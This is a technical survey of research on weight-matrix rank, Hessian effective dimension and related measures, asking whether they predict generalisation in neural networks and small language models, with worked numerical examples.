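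With learning rate μ and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ and then subtracts the new gradient. After n steps, the weight matrix is the sum of two parts:

- the matrix from n steps ago, multiplied by (1 − 2μλ)^n
- a weighted sum of the last n batch gradients, with rank at most nB

The first part fades exponentially, including whatever remains of the random initial weights. Galanti and colleagues conclude that, late in training, the matrix is within a relative error ε of one with rank at most

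B log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

This holds for any data, provided that μλ is below 0.5 and the ratio of the size of the weights at one step to their size at the previous step approaches 1. For a convolutional layer, the limit is multiplied by the number of image positions at which the layer applies its filters.

The limit is usually far larger than the matrix's dimensions. It is about 3.8 million with batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and an error of 10%. Galanti and colleagues also trained a network with layers 10,000 units wide and batches of six examples. Its limit is below 10,000 at any error of 30% or more.

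But the formula does predict which settings lower the rank, and the results of experiments with several architectures matched its predictions. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay reduced the number of singular values above a thousandth of the largest. Without weight decay, batch size had very little effect. Smaller batches also made the large singular values larger and the small ones smaller, so the count may have fallen partly because the largest value, which sets the cut-off, rose.

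Depth adds a second reason. Suppose several weight matrices in a row, with no non-linear function between them, multiply to give a matrix A with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that the smallest possible sum of squared weights for L such layers is

L(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

Suppose one matrix has singular values 2 and 0, and another has singular values 1 and 1. With one layer, their weight decay penalties are 4 and 2, so weight decay favours the rank-2 matrix. With two layers, both penalties are 4. With ten layers, the penalties are about 11.5 and 20, so weight decay favours the rank-1 matrix.

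The theorem requires hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. It describes the weights with the lowest penalty, which gradient descent may not find. Huh and colleagues called the general tendency a "low-rank simplicity bias" in 2021. For networks with non-linear functions, Ledent and colleagues report that similar results hold only under specific circumstances. They add that most of this research finds low rank in the activations, which is closely related but not equivalent to low rank in the weights.

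Chen and colleagues prove a more extreme result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the gradient, including weight decay, is zero for every batch of a given size, the hidden weight matrix has rank at most 1. The total gradient must stay zero when one example in a batch is replaced with another, so all examples must contribute the same gradient, and the weight matrix must be proportional to that shared gradient.

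Each example's contribution to the gradient is a multiple of its own input. If two inputs point in different directions, their contributions can be equal, as this condition requires, only if both are zero. The weight matrix is then zero too, so for ordinary data the theorem covers only a network whose hidden weights are all zero.

Chen and colleagues recognise that the condition may be unrealistic and prove a version for small gradients. If no batch gradient is larger than ε, the weights are within 2Bε/λ′ of a rank-1 matrix, where B is the batch size and λ′ is their weight-decay strength. They measured gradients of up to 92 on handwritten digits. With their batch size of 64 and a weight decay of 1, this gives a bound of almost 12,000. A random matrix of the same shape, with entries of typical size 0.1, has a total size of about 507. The theorem therefore does not explain the low ranks they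 observed.

### Lower rank and smaller gaps

On 9,000 handwritten digits, increasing the weight decay from 0.00001 to 1 reduced the stable rank of the hidden weights from 600 to about 1, and the strongest weight decay gave the smallest generalisation gap. On California house prices, the stable rank was close to 1 with a weight decay of 0.1 or more, but the smallest gap came with a weight decay of 0.05.

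A network with a small gap between training and test error can still have a high error on both. For example, a network that predicts the average house price for every district has almost no gap, because it is about equally wrong on training and test data. On the house-price data, stronger weight decay raised the training error. Chen and colleagues also plot the absolute value of the gap. The gap changed sign during training on both datasets, so some of the lowest points in the plot are moments when the training and test errors crossed.

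Galanti and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing settings under which every network fitted the training data perfectly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and a fixed learning rate and weight decay. Smaller batches gave lower ranks and steadily higher test accuracy. But batch size also changes gradient noise, which could affect test accuracy in ways unrelated to rank. They describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal, and think that low rank is probably not necessary for generalisation.

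### Forcing the stable rank down

A more direct test is to set the stable rank during training. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, do this for each weight matrix at every training step:

1. Divide the matrix by its largest singular value, so that this value becomes 1. This step alone is an existing method called spectral normalisation.
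2. Split the matrix into its strongest direction and the remainder.
3. Add up the squares of the remainder's entries. If the total is more than r − 1, where r is the target stable rank, shrink the remainder until it equals r − 1.
4. Add the strongest direction back.

The extra steps don't require computing any more singular values, so the method takes about as much computation as spectral normalisation. In the main experiments, r was 30% or 50% of the largest rank the matrix could have.

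They expect a benefit because a low stable rank can make a layer less sensitive to noise. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the input is a signal x plus random noise with standard deviation ‖x‖ in every direction. The average squared size of the noise in the output, divided by that of the signal, is ‖x‖² times the sum of W's squared singular values, divided by ‖Wx‖². This ratio is smallest when the signal lies along W's strongest direction, where it equals the stable rank. A low stable rank therefore allows a layer to amplify the signal more than the noise, but only if the signal lies in the right direction.

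Sanyal and colleagues trained five kinds of image-recognition network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, with five runs each. Stable rank normalisation gave higher test accuracy than standard training for all five, and beat or roughly equalled spectral normalisation. For ResNet-110, accuracy was 72.4% with standard training, 71.5% with spectral normalisation and 73.1% with stable rank normalisation with a target of 30%.

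The comparison with spectral normalisation is more informative because the largest singular value is 1 in both cases, so the gain of 1.6 percentage points must come from shrinking the other singular values. The gain over standard training is only 0.7 points.

The method can lower the stable rank by shrinking directions without removing any. For a 100 by 100 matrix whose singular values all equal 1, a target stable rank of 30 leaves one singular value at 1 and reduces the other 99 to about 0.54. The stable rank falls from 100 to 30, but the exact rank is still 100 and the effective rank is about 99.7. An improvement in accuracy here would not be evidence that the network benefits from using fewer directions.

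Sanyal and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Networks with normalised stable rank memorised fewer of these labels in the same number of epochs, which Sanyal and colleagues count as better generalisation. Researchers who study plasticity use nearly the same task but conclude that a network that fits random labels less well has lost some of its ability to learn. Both readings can be right, since a constraint that makes random labels harder to fit may do no harm on real ones. But slower fitting alone does not show that a network will do better on new data.

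They also report lower values on three measures of complexity. Stable rank normalisation beat spectral normalisation in seven of nine comparisons. One of these measures, a version of the bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, contains the sum of stable ranks, so its lower value is partly a direct result of the method.

Reducing stable rank too far can make a network perform worse. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Limiting the discriminator's stable rank to 50% or 70% of the maximum improved the images on CIFAR-10. At 10%, the discriminator could no longer distinguish real images from generated ones, and image quality dropped sharply.

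### Low rank or small weights?

Weight decay could improve generalisation and lower rank separately. Jiang and colleagues warn that a training setting can change both a measure and the generalisation gap even when the measure itself has no effect on the gap. Their results for weight decay fit that description. When they varied only the weight decay, ordering the networks by its strength, in the direction researchers expect, predicted the gap well, with a score of 0.74. The spectral bound hardly predicted the gap at all, scoring −0.07.

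Stable rank normalisation acts directly on the stable rank, but its gains could come from smaller weights rather than lower rank itself, as could those of ordinary weight decay. Once the largest singular value is 1, the stable rank equals the sum of the squared weights, so lowering one lowers the other. The method then in effect limits the size of the weights outside the strongest direction.

The effective rank and the exact rank would allow a cleaner test, because they can change while the largest singular value and the sum of squared singular values stay fixed. For example, a matrix with singular values 1, ½, ½, ½ and ½ and one with singular values 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 match on both quantities, so both have a stable rank of 2. Their exact ranks are 5 and 2, and their effective ranks are about 4.8 and 2. If networks with the second kind of matrix generalised better at the same training loss,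 the number of directions would be a more likely cause than the size of the weights. The experiments on weight decay and stable rank normalisation did not make this comparison.

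## Does a Hessian with few large eigenvalues go with better generalisation?

Among networks that fit their training data about equally well, those with fewer large Hessian eigenvalues usually generalise better, but this relation did not hold in a set of networks trained with a wide range of learning rates. In linear regression, a long tail of small eigenvalues can even make overfitting harmless. Most of these measures are also basically flawed because rescaling the weights can change them without changing what the network computes.

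### Counting the parameters that the data determine

Most of this research uses the effective dimension. For Hessian eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and a chosen positive constant α, it is

effective dimension = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

With eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the four terms are 0.990, 0.909, 0.5 and 0.010, and the effective dimension is 2.41. It is 2.99 with α = 0.1 and 1.50 with α = 10. If no eigenvalue is negative, the effective dimension is at most the exact rank and approaches it as α approaches zero. Negative eigenvalues can make the sum meaningless. For example, an eigenvalue of −0.9 contributes −9 when α = 1.

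David MacKay, who worked on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s, interpreted the sum as the number of parameters that the data have determined. Suppose that, before training, each parameter has a normal distribution with variance 1/α. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, a curvature of λ along some direction reduces the variance there from 1/α to 1/(λ + α). The data therefore remove a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the variance, which is that direction's term in the sum. In the example, they remove 99% of the variance along the first direction, half along the third and 1% along the fourth. The calculation is exact for linear regression with normally distributed noise. For a neural network, it treats the loss as quadratic around the solution, which is an approximation.

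More data should therefore raise the effective dimension, and Maddox and colleagues saw it rise in a small Bayesian network as they added training points. A low effective dimension suggests better generalisation only when the networks being compared have the same training data.

In linear regression, the prediction error also depends directly on the effective dimension N. If the assumed distribution of the parameters is correct and the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error on new outcomes at the same n inputs is 1 + N/n. With N = 2.41 and n = 100, the error is about 2.4% above the minimum set by the noise.

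### Width, depth and double descent

As networks get larger, their test loss sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Maddox and colleagues saw this pattern in the ResNet18 networks from the first section, which they trained on CIFAR-100. Effective dimension also fell during the second fall. The researchers also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks with about 100,000 to at least 1.6 million parameters. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training images but had high test loss and high effective dimension. Deeper networks had lower values of both.

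The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the generalisation gap among networks with a training loss below 0.1. The path norm depends only on the weights. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones, and takes the square root of the summed outputs. The noise measures are high if a little random noise in the weights raises the training error.

| Measure | ResNet18, varying width | Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | ResNet18 with 20% wrong labels |
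|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Logarithm of path norm | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Path norm | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity to noise | −0.86 | −0.89 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity to noise scaled to each weight | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Effective dimension and the logarithm of the path norm both correlated well with generalisation in all three experiments. Across test loss, test error and the generalisation gap, the log path norm had the higher correlation in six of nine comparisons. Maddox and colleagues still prefer effective dimension because it has a clearer interpretation and because the log path norm is highly sensitive to experimental details, such as the size of the models compared.

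A strong correlation was also easy to get in the first experiment, because only the width varied and wider networks generalised better once they fitted the data. Any quantity that falls steadily with width would have correlated strongly with the generalisation gap. The experiment that varied both width and depth is a harder test.

The restriction to low training loss is essential because a network too small to fit the data can have both a low effective dimension and a high test loss.

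The estimates for the large networks used only about 100 leading eigenvalues, so they could not exceed about 100. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Hessians of trained classifiers tend to have about one outlier eigenvalue per class, so these estimates may reflect little besides the outliers. As a check, Maddox and colleagues computed every eigenvalue for fully connected networks with up to 6,000 parameters, trained to separate two spirals of points. As depth increased, both test loss and effective dimension rose and then fell. Increasing the width made little difference to either once the networks fitted the data.

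### Moving along the flat directions

If flat directions contain no information, large movements along them should not change the predictions. Maddox and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,181 parameters that separated two classes of points in a plane. They moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the space spanned by the 500 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Every point kept its original label. Moving the weights by only 0.1 within the space spanned by the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

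They repeated the test on a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the weights in directions outside the top 200 eigenvectors left more than 99% of the predicted classes unchanged, on both training and test images.

The result for test images is more interesting because the Hessian was computed from the training data alone. This result supports the idea that the network has a much shorter description than its parameter count suggests. It does not show that networks with more flat directions generalise better, since a network could be insensitive to most of its weights and still predict poorly.

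### Why would larger networks have fewer determined parameters?

Wilson restates the argument in terms of volume. While a network is too small to fit the data, extra parameters let it fit more, and the effective dimension rises. Once many weight settings fit the data perfectly, adding parameters increases the share of their volume that flat solutions occupy, so training is more likely to reach a flat solution. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that flat solutions may be common enough to find without gradient descent.

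His argument for linear regression is less convincing. He argues that extra features spread the signal over more parameters, so the data determine each one less and the effective dimension falls. The data do determine each parameter less, but the effective dimension can rise. With α = 1 and a single training example whose d features all equal 1, the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is d. The data remove a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the uncertainty about each parameter, and summing over the d parameters gives an effective dimension of d/(d + 1). Going from 1 feature to 99 lowers the fraction per parameter from 50% to 1%, but raises the effective dimension from 0.5 to 0.99.

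Adding a feature to a linear model cannot lower the effective dimension if α and the existing features stay the same, because none of the ordered eigenvalues decreases. Maddox and colleagues report that the effective dimension rose and fell with the test error as they added noise features to a linear model with 200 examples. The fall must have had another cause, such as a change in the scale of the features or in α.

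### Later tests

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, call the effective dimension N the "soft rank" and set α equal to the weight decay coefficient. They prove that, with n training examples and weak weight decay, the expected generalisation gap in the loss approaches N/n as n grows. An effective dimension of 500 with 10,000 examples would give a gap of about 0.05. The proof requires the network's probabilities to be calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and its errors to be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.

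If the network is not calibrated, the estimate needs an extra factor that compares the network's errors with its predicted uncertainty. An overfitted network makes almost no errors on its training data, so this factor cannot be estimated from that data. Consistent with this, Shoham and colleagues found that effective dimension predicted the generalisation gap less well as overfitting increased.

They trained three kinds of small network on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographed house numbers, with between 5,000 and 20,000 examples and various training settings. They computed each measure on the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the standard classification loss. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. A correlation of 0.84 means the measure ordered about 92% of pairs of networks correctly.

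| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.84 |
| Sum of ½ log(1 + λ/α) over the eigenvalues | 0.82 |
| Effective dimension, K-FAC approximation | 0.78 |
| Sum of the eigenvalues | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

Counting the eigenvalues therefore worked much better here than adding them up or taking the largest. But the comparison favours the first three measures because they contain the weight decay coefficient, which differed between networks. Stronger weight decay lowers all three even if the eigenvalues stay the same, and it also often narrows the gap. Applying one fixed α to every network would show how much of the correlation comes from curvature.

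Wang and Roberts (2023) report a less favourable result in *SANE*. They compared 225 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with learning rates from small to very large. The correlation between effective dimension and validation loss was −0.15 for the final networks and −0.12 for networks stopped early. Both figures should have been clearly positive if a lower effective dimension meant better generalisation.

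Wang and Roberts blame the fixed α. With large learning rates, the eigenvalues occasionally spiked during training, and the effective dimension then approached the number of eigenvalues they had computed. They therefore multiplied α by the Hessian's second-largest eigenvalue, and the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.54. For example, if a spike multiplies the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 by 100, the effective dimension rises from 2.41 to 3.49 with α fixed at 1, but stays at 2.41 with α set to a tenth of the second-largest eigenvalue. However, even the adjusted measure stayed level while the validation loss rose, so it did not indicate overfitting.

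### A bound that depends on effective dimension

The generalisation bounds based on weight matrices are too loose to be informative for practical networks. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, prove one based on curvature, for regression with squared error and an L2 penalty. They ask how much the predictions depend on the noise in the training labels:

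1. A small change in one label moves the fitted weights by an amount proportional to the inverse of the Hessian times that example's output gradient.
2. The inner product of this movement with another example's output gradient gives the change in the prediction for that example.
3. A classical inequality turns these sensitivities into a limit on how much the predictions vary with the noise.

The limit, averaged over all examples, depends on the trace of (H⁻¹G)², where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and H is the Hessian including the penalty. If the remainder is zero, this trace is the sum of the squared terms of the effective dimension. For example, if G has eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and the penalty adds 1 to each, the trace is 2.06.

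Call this quantity D, let R be the expected training loss and σ² the variance of the noise, and assume that the noise is normally distributed. The expected generalisation gap is then at most

√(8RDσ²/n) + 2Dσ²/n

With D = 100, R = 0.5, σ² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap is 0.22. This is informative because the loss is half the squared error, so the noise alone contributes 0.5 to the loss on new labels. The bound applies to new labels at the same inputs, not to new inputs. It also assumes that training ends at a minimum where the predictions respond regularly to changes in the labels. Kharel and colleagues report that scores based on the bound closely followed the observed gaps in their experiments.

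They also show that if the output gradients of all the examples lie within a distance ε of K points, and the remainder is zero, then D is at most K + ε²/λ, where λ is the curvature that the penalty adds. For ten clusters with a radius of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, D is at most 11, however many parameters the network has. This fits the class structure behind the outliers in classifiers' Hessians, though the theorem is about regression.

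A flatter Hessian can be worse under this bound. If G has an eigenvalue of 1 along some direction and the penalty adds 0.1, that direction contributes 0.83 to D. If a negative remainder lowers the curvature there by 0.5, the contribution rises to 2.78, because the weights respond more strongly to noise in the labels. It helps to have few directions along which the outputs change, and a flat Hessian is a sign of this only when the remainder is small.

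### When a long tail of small eigenvalues helps

In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs, apart from a constant factor and assuming that the inputs average zero. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and colleagues used this case in 2020 to explain benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. They studied the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, and defined two effective ranks for the eigenvalues that remain after removing the k largest:

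r = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

The first is the trace ratio of the tail. The second also equals the number of eigenvalues in the tail when they are all equal, and it is never smaller than r. Take k to be the smallest number for which r is at least a certain multiple of the number of examples n. Up to constant factors, noise in the labels then adds

σ²(k/n + n/R)

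to the error on new data. The k strong directions should be few, but the tail should spread over far more directions than there are examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, five eigenvalues of 1 and a tail of 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001. Each example has a small component in the tail, with a squared length of about 10 (the sum of the tail's eigenvalues, T). In so many dimensions, the tail components of different examples are almost perpendicular, which has two consequences:

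- The model can absorb the noise in each label separately by using that example's own tail component. This has nearly the same effect on the five strong directions as an L2 penalty of strength T. The summed curvature along those directions is about 1,000, so the penalty shrinks the learned signal by only about 1%.
- A new input is almost perpendicular to all the stored noise. The noise that reaches its prediction has variance σ²n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)/T², which is σ²n/R, or 1% of the noise variance.

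The five strong directions add another 0.5%. The model has memorised every error in its training labels, and this raises its test error by about 1.5% of the noise variance in total.

The effective dimension is misleading for this model. Using summed curvature and α = 10, it is about 5 without the tail and about 500 with it, although the tail does little harm. Replacing the tail with a shorter one of 2,000 eigenvalues of 0.005, which have the same total, makes the model worse but lowers the effective dimension. For normally distributed inputs, the effective dimension falls to about 440, while n/R rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which lets much more noise into the predictions.

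Wilson describes these effective ranks as closely related to effective dimension. The two measures are similar for directions with large eigenvalues but can differ for the tail of small ones, which contains most of a neural network's eigenvalues. We can't conclude from the linear theory that the small eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian make overfitting harmless in the same way.

### Rescaling the weights

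A more basic objection applies to nearly every measure of curvature. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that one can make a good solution arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, it is enough to multiply the weights into a layer by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10.

Consider two copies of the two-weight network with the loss

½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + ½(w₃w₄ − 1)²

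When all four weights are 1, the loss is zero and the Hessian's two non-zero eigenvalues are both 2. Changing w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1 leaves the product w₁w₂ at 1, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input. But the eigenvalue for this pair of weights is w₁² + w₂², which rises from 2 to 100.01.

| Measure | All weights 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 2 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.00 |
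| Effective rank | 2 | 1.10 |
| Effective dimension (α = 1) | 1.33 | 1.66 |

The stable rank and effective rank fall, which would suggest a simpler network, but the effective dimension rises, which would suggest a more complex one. The network's error on new data stays exactly the same.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) concludes that such rescaling changes any measure that depends only on the Hessian. Exact rank is an exception, but it is of little use for real networks because it counts their many tiny eigenvalues the same as large ones.

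Maddox and colleagues respond by comparing only models with the same parameterisation. But both settings in the example belong to the same network, so this response works only if training also tends to produce similarly balanced weights. Wilson accepts that flat solutions that do not generalise better are easy to construct, but thinks the link between flatness and generalisation is real, because flatter solutions are easier to compress.

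Weight decay gives a better reason to expect balanced weights. In the example, w₁² + w₂² is 2 before the rescaling and 100.01 after, so weight decay strongly favours the original weights. Shoham and colleagues argue that good minima therefore cannot be arbitrarily sharp when training includes weight decay, unless the network is extremely confident in its mistakes. They add that as the penalty goes to zero, so does their α, and the effective dimension approaches the exact rank. This answers the objection for networks near a minimum of the penalised loss, but not for networks trained without weight decay.

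Another option is to correct for the size of the weights. Relative flatness does this by combining a layer's curvature with the magnitude of its weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends this measure to convolutional layers. In the example, the curvature along w₁ alone is w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 1 in both settings.

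Relative flatness adds up curvature instead of counting directions, but a similar correction works for rank. Multiplying each entry of the Hessian by its two corresponding weights gives a matrix that the rescaling doesn't change, so all four measures in the table stay the same too. However, this correction also removes all curvature along any weight that is zero.

Larger weights can also flatten the loss, because they make a classifier more confident and the curvature shrinks as confidence grows. Granziol (2020) argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that networks trained with an L2 penalty should therefore be sharper than those trained without one, even though they generalise better. He found this in models ranging from logistic regression to residual networks, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100. Setting α equal to the weight decay coefficient may partly compensate, since a stronger penalty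 then raises α along with the curvature.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is a measure of complexity that rescaling does not change. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings fit equally well. It describes how fast the volume of low-loss parameters near a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls. If the volume with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^c, ignoring logarithmic factors, the coefficient is c.

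For the loss w², the good parameters lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval whose length is proportional to ε^½, so the coefficient is ½. A flat direction adds nothing, because the volume along it does not shrink as ε does. If the loss around a minimum is quadratic in d directions and constant in the rest, the coefficient is therefore d/2. Doubling the coefficient gives a count of directions that can be compared with the Hessian's rank.

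Rescaling the weights, or any other smooth and reversible change of variables, stretches small volumes near the solution by a limited factor, so it does not change the exponent. In the four-weight example, the coefficient is 1 before and after the rescaling.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank of the Hessian is at most twice the local learning coefficient. The theorem applies at any local minimum of the expected loss on new data, if the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Their proof has three steps:

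1. If the Hessian has rank r, a smooth change of variables turns the loss near the minimum into u₁² + … + uᵣ² plus a function of the other variables. That function is never negative and has no second-order part.
2. Adding it can only reduce the volume of good parameters, so it cannot lower the coefficient.
3. The squared terms alone have a coefficient of r/2, so the full coefficient is at least r/2.

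A low coefficient therefore guarantees a low Hessian rank, but the converse is false. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, so its Hessian there has rank 0. The parameters with loss below ε lie between −ε^¼ and ε^¼, which gives a coefficient of ¼. With 100 parameters and a loss of w₁⁴ + … + w₁₀₀⁴, the coefficient is 25, but the Hessian at the minimum is still zero. Measures based on that Hessian can't distinguish this loss from a constant one, although moving any one weight from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1.

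This also happens in simple networks. Muta and Imaizumi study a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 26 parameters. The correct function needs only one hidden unit. They compare three weight settings that all compute this function exactly.

| The spare hidden unit's weights | Hessian rank | Twice the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Zero incoming, non-zero outgoing | 14 | 14 |
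| Non-zero incoming, zero outgoing | 21 | 21 |
| All zero | 12 | 14 |

In the last case, changing only the spare unit's incoming weights or only its outgoing weights has no effect on the output. Changing both by a small amount t changes the output by about t² and the squared error by about t⁴, so the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction.

The three settings have the same error on new data but different coefficients. So the coefficient, like exact rank, is unaffected by a change of variables but can differ between weights that compute the same function. It describes the region around a solution, including the other functions that small changes to the weights would produce.

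For larger networks, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the solution. In small networks with GELU, a smooth activation function, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimate. With ReLU, which is not analytic, the results did not clearly support this limit.

Muta and Imaizumi cite earlier experiments in which solutions with lower coefficients tended to generalise better. They also bound the generalisation gap near a solution that fits the training data perfectly. The bound's main term is 96√(2cLB/n), where c is the coefficient, L limits how fast the loss changes, B is the largest possible loss nearby and n is the number of training examples. For the 26-parameter network, with c = 7 and L = B = 1, this term is below 1 only when n exceeds about 129,000.

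## What does the rank of weight matrices say about language models?

The rank of a language model's weight matrices helps predict how much the model can be compressed, and a sharp fall in stable rank can precede a failed training run. Rank is a poor guide to how well a model predicts text or responds to fine-tuning. Batch size, weight decay and other training settings affect both rank and performance, but the changes in the two often do not correspond.

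### One matrix in 108 small models

The last weight matrix in a language model, the unembedding matrix, turns d numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its rank is at most d, so the scores can vary in at most d directions. If its effective rank is far below d, the model might have too few directions to tell tokens apart. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for this claim came almost entirely from one family of open models, Pythia.

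Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models of their own, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters (excluding embeddings). The vocabulary had 50,304 tokens. Across the models, d ranged from 64 to 768, and they report effective rank as a percentage of d. Most of the models trained on 8 billion tokens and differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate or how far the learning rate fell by the end. The rest trained on up to 128 billion tokens.

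Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among models with 4 million parameters and a loss around 6.5.

The table shows the rank correlation between effective rank and several kinds of loss. A negative value means that higher effective rank went with lower loss.

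| Loss measured | Correlation | Adjusted for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| On text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| On program code, without fine-tuning | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| After rounding the weights to fewer bits | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| On mathematical web pages, after fine-tuning on them | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| On the original data, after the same fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 |

Only the adjusted figure for rounded weights is statistically significant, so the effective rank adds little once the training settings are known. But if larger batches lowered the loss by raising the rank, adjusting for batch size would remove that real effect too.

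The relation may also be stronger in larger models. For loss on text like the training data, the adjusted correlation was about zero at 4 million parameters but −0.48 at 75 million, the only size at which it was significant. Each correlation is based on only 18 models.

The loss on ordinary text predicted the loss on code better than effective rank did, but neither reliably predicted performance after fine-tuning. Among the models with 28 to 75 million parameters, those with a lower effective rank did somewhat better after fine-tuning, though not consistently. The fine-tuned models ended with similar losses on the original data, so forgetting hardly depended on rank. Kulkarni and colleagues used almost the same fine-tuning settings throughout, and better-chosen settings might have changed these results.

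Low rank hurt performance most after quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. Among the smallest models, the loss after rounding rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Some of these models with very low rank performed well before rounding but badly afterwards. The pattern was inconsistent in models with 75 million parameters.

### Does low rank make small models decline?

Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, gets worse at predicting text towards the end of training, and the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply at the same time. Earlier researchers blamed the low rank for the decline. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration, except that each layer applied its attention and feed-forward parts one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the performance nor the rank of this model collapsed.

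They then trained a version on only 8 billion tokens with small batches. Its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss did not rise, so low rank alone is not enough to cause a decline in performance at that stage of training. However, they trained this version on far less text than Pythia-14M, so training may have ended before a decline would have begun.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe low rank as neither necessary nor sufficient for the decline. The experiment does not test whether it is necessary, because the only model that declined also lost rank. That model also differed from the others in that its rank fell abruptly rather than gradually and its unembedding matrix had a much larger top singular value. Either difference could matter more than the level of the rank.

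### Which settings change the rank

Larger batches gave a higher effective rank at every model size, although the difference was small in the larger models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the gradient of a small batch and push many rows of the matrix in the same direction. The loss was lowest at a medium batch size, so models trained with very large batches had a high rank but a worse loss.

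Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of 1% or zero, also raised the rank and the loss. Changing the peak learning rate strongly affected the loss but had very little effect on the rank.

In experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, the rank rose and the loss fell as the amount of training text increased. However, to keep the number of steps constant, they also increased the batch size from 32 to 512 sequences. Larger batches raise the rank by themselves, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the text.

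Effective rank also depends on the model's design. Using one matrix for both input and output embeddings raised it from 74% to 81% at 28 million parameters and from 85% to 88% at 75 million. The loss got slightly worse in the smaller model and slightly better in the larger one.

### Why would weight decay raise the rank?

Stronger weight decay consistently raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix in these models, whereas the theory of weight decay described earlier predicts lower rank. The limit that Galanti and colleagues proved does not strictly contradict this result. It depends on the rank of each batch's gradient, and a batch of 32 sequences contains 65,536 token positions, far more than the matrix's largest possible rank of 768. The limit therefore allows any rank. But other experiments also found that decay lowers the rank:

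| Source | Matrix | Rank with stronger decay |
|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Unembedding matrix | Higher |
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* | First layer of a small network | Slightly higher |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Products of two attention matrices | Lower |
| *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning* | Average over many matrices | Lower |

The choice of measure does not explain the conflict, because *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses a normalised effective rank and reports that it fell with stronger weight decay until the weights themselves collapsed. The optimiser does not seem to be the reason either. Kulkarni and colleagues used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) reports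 that the rank also fell with this kind of decay.

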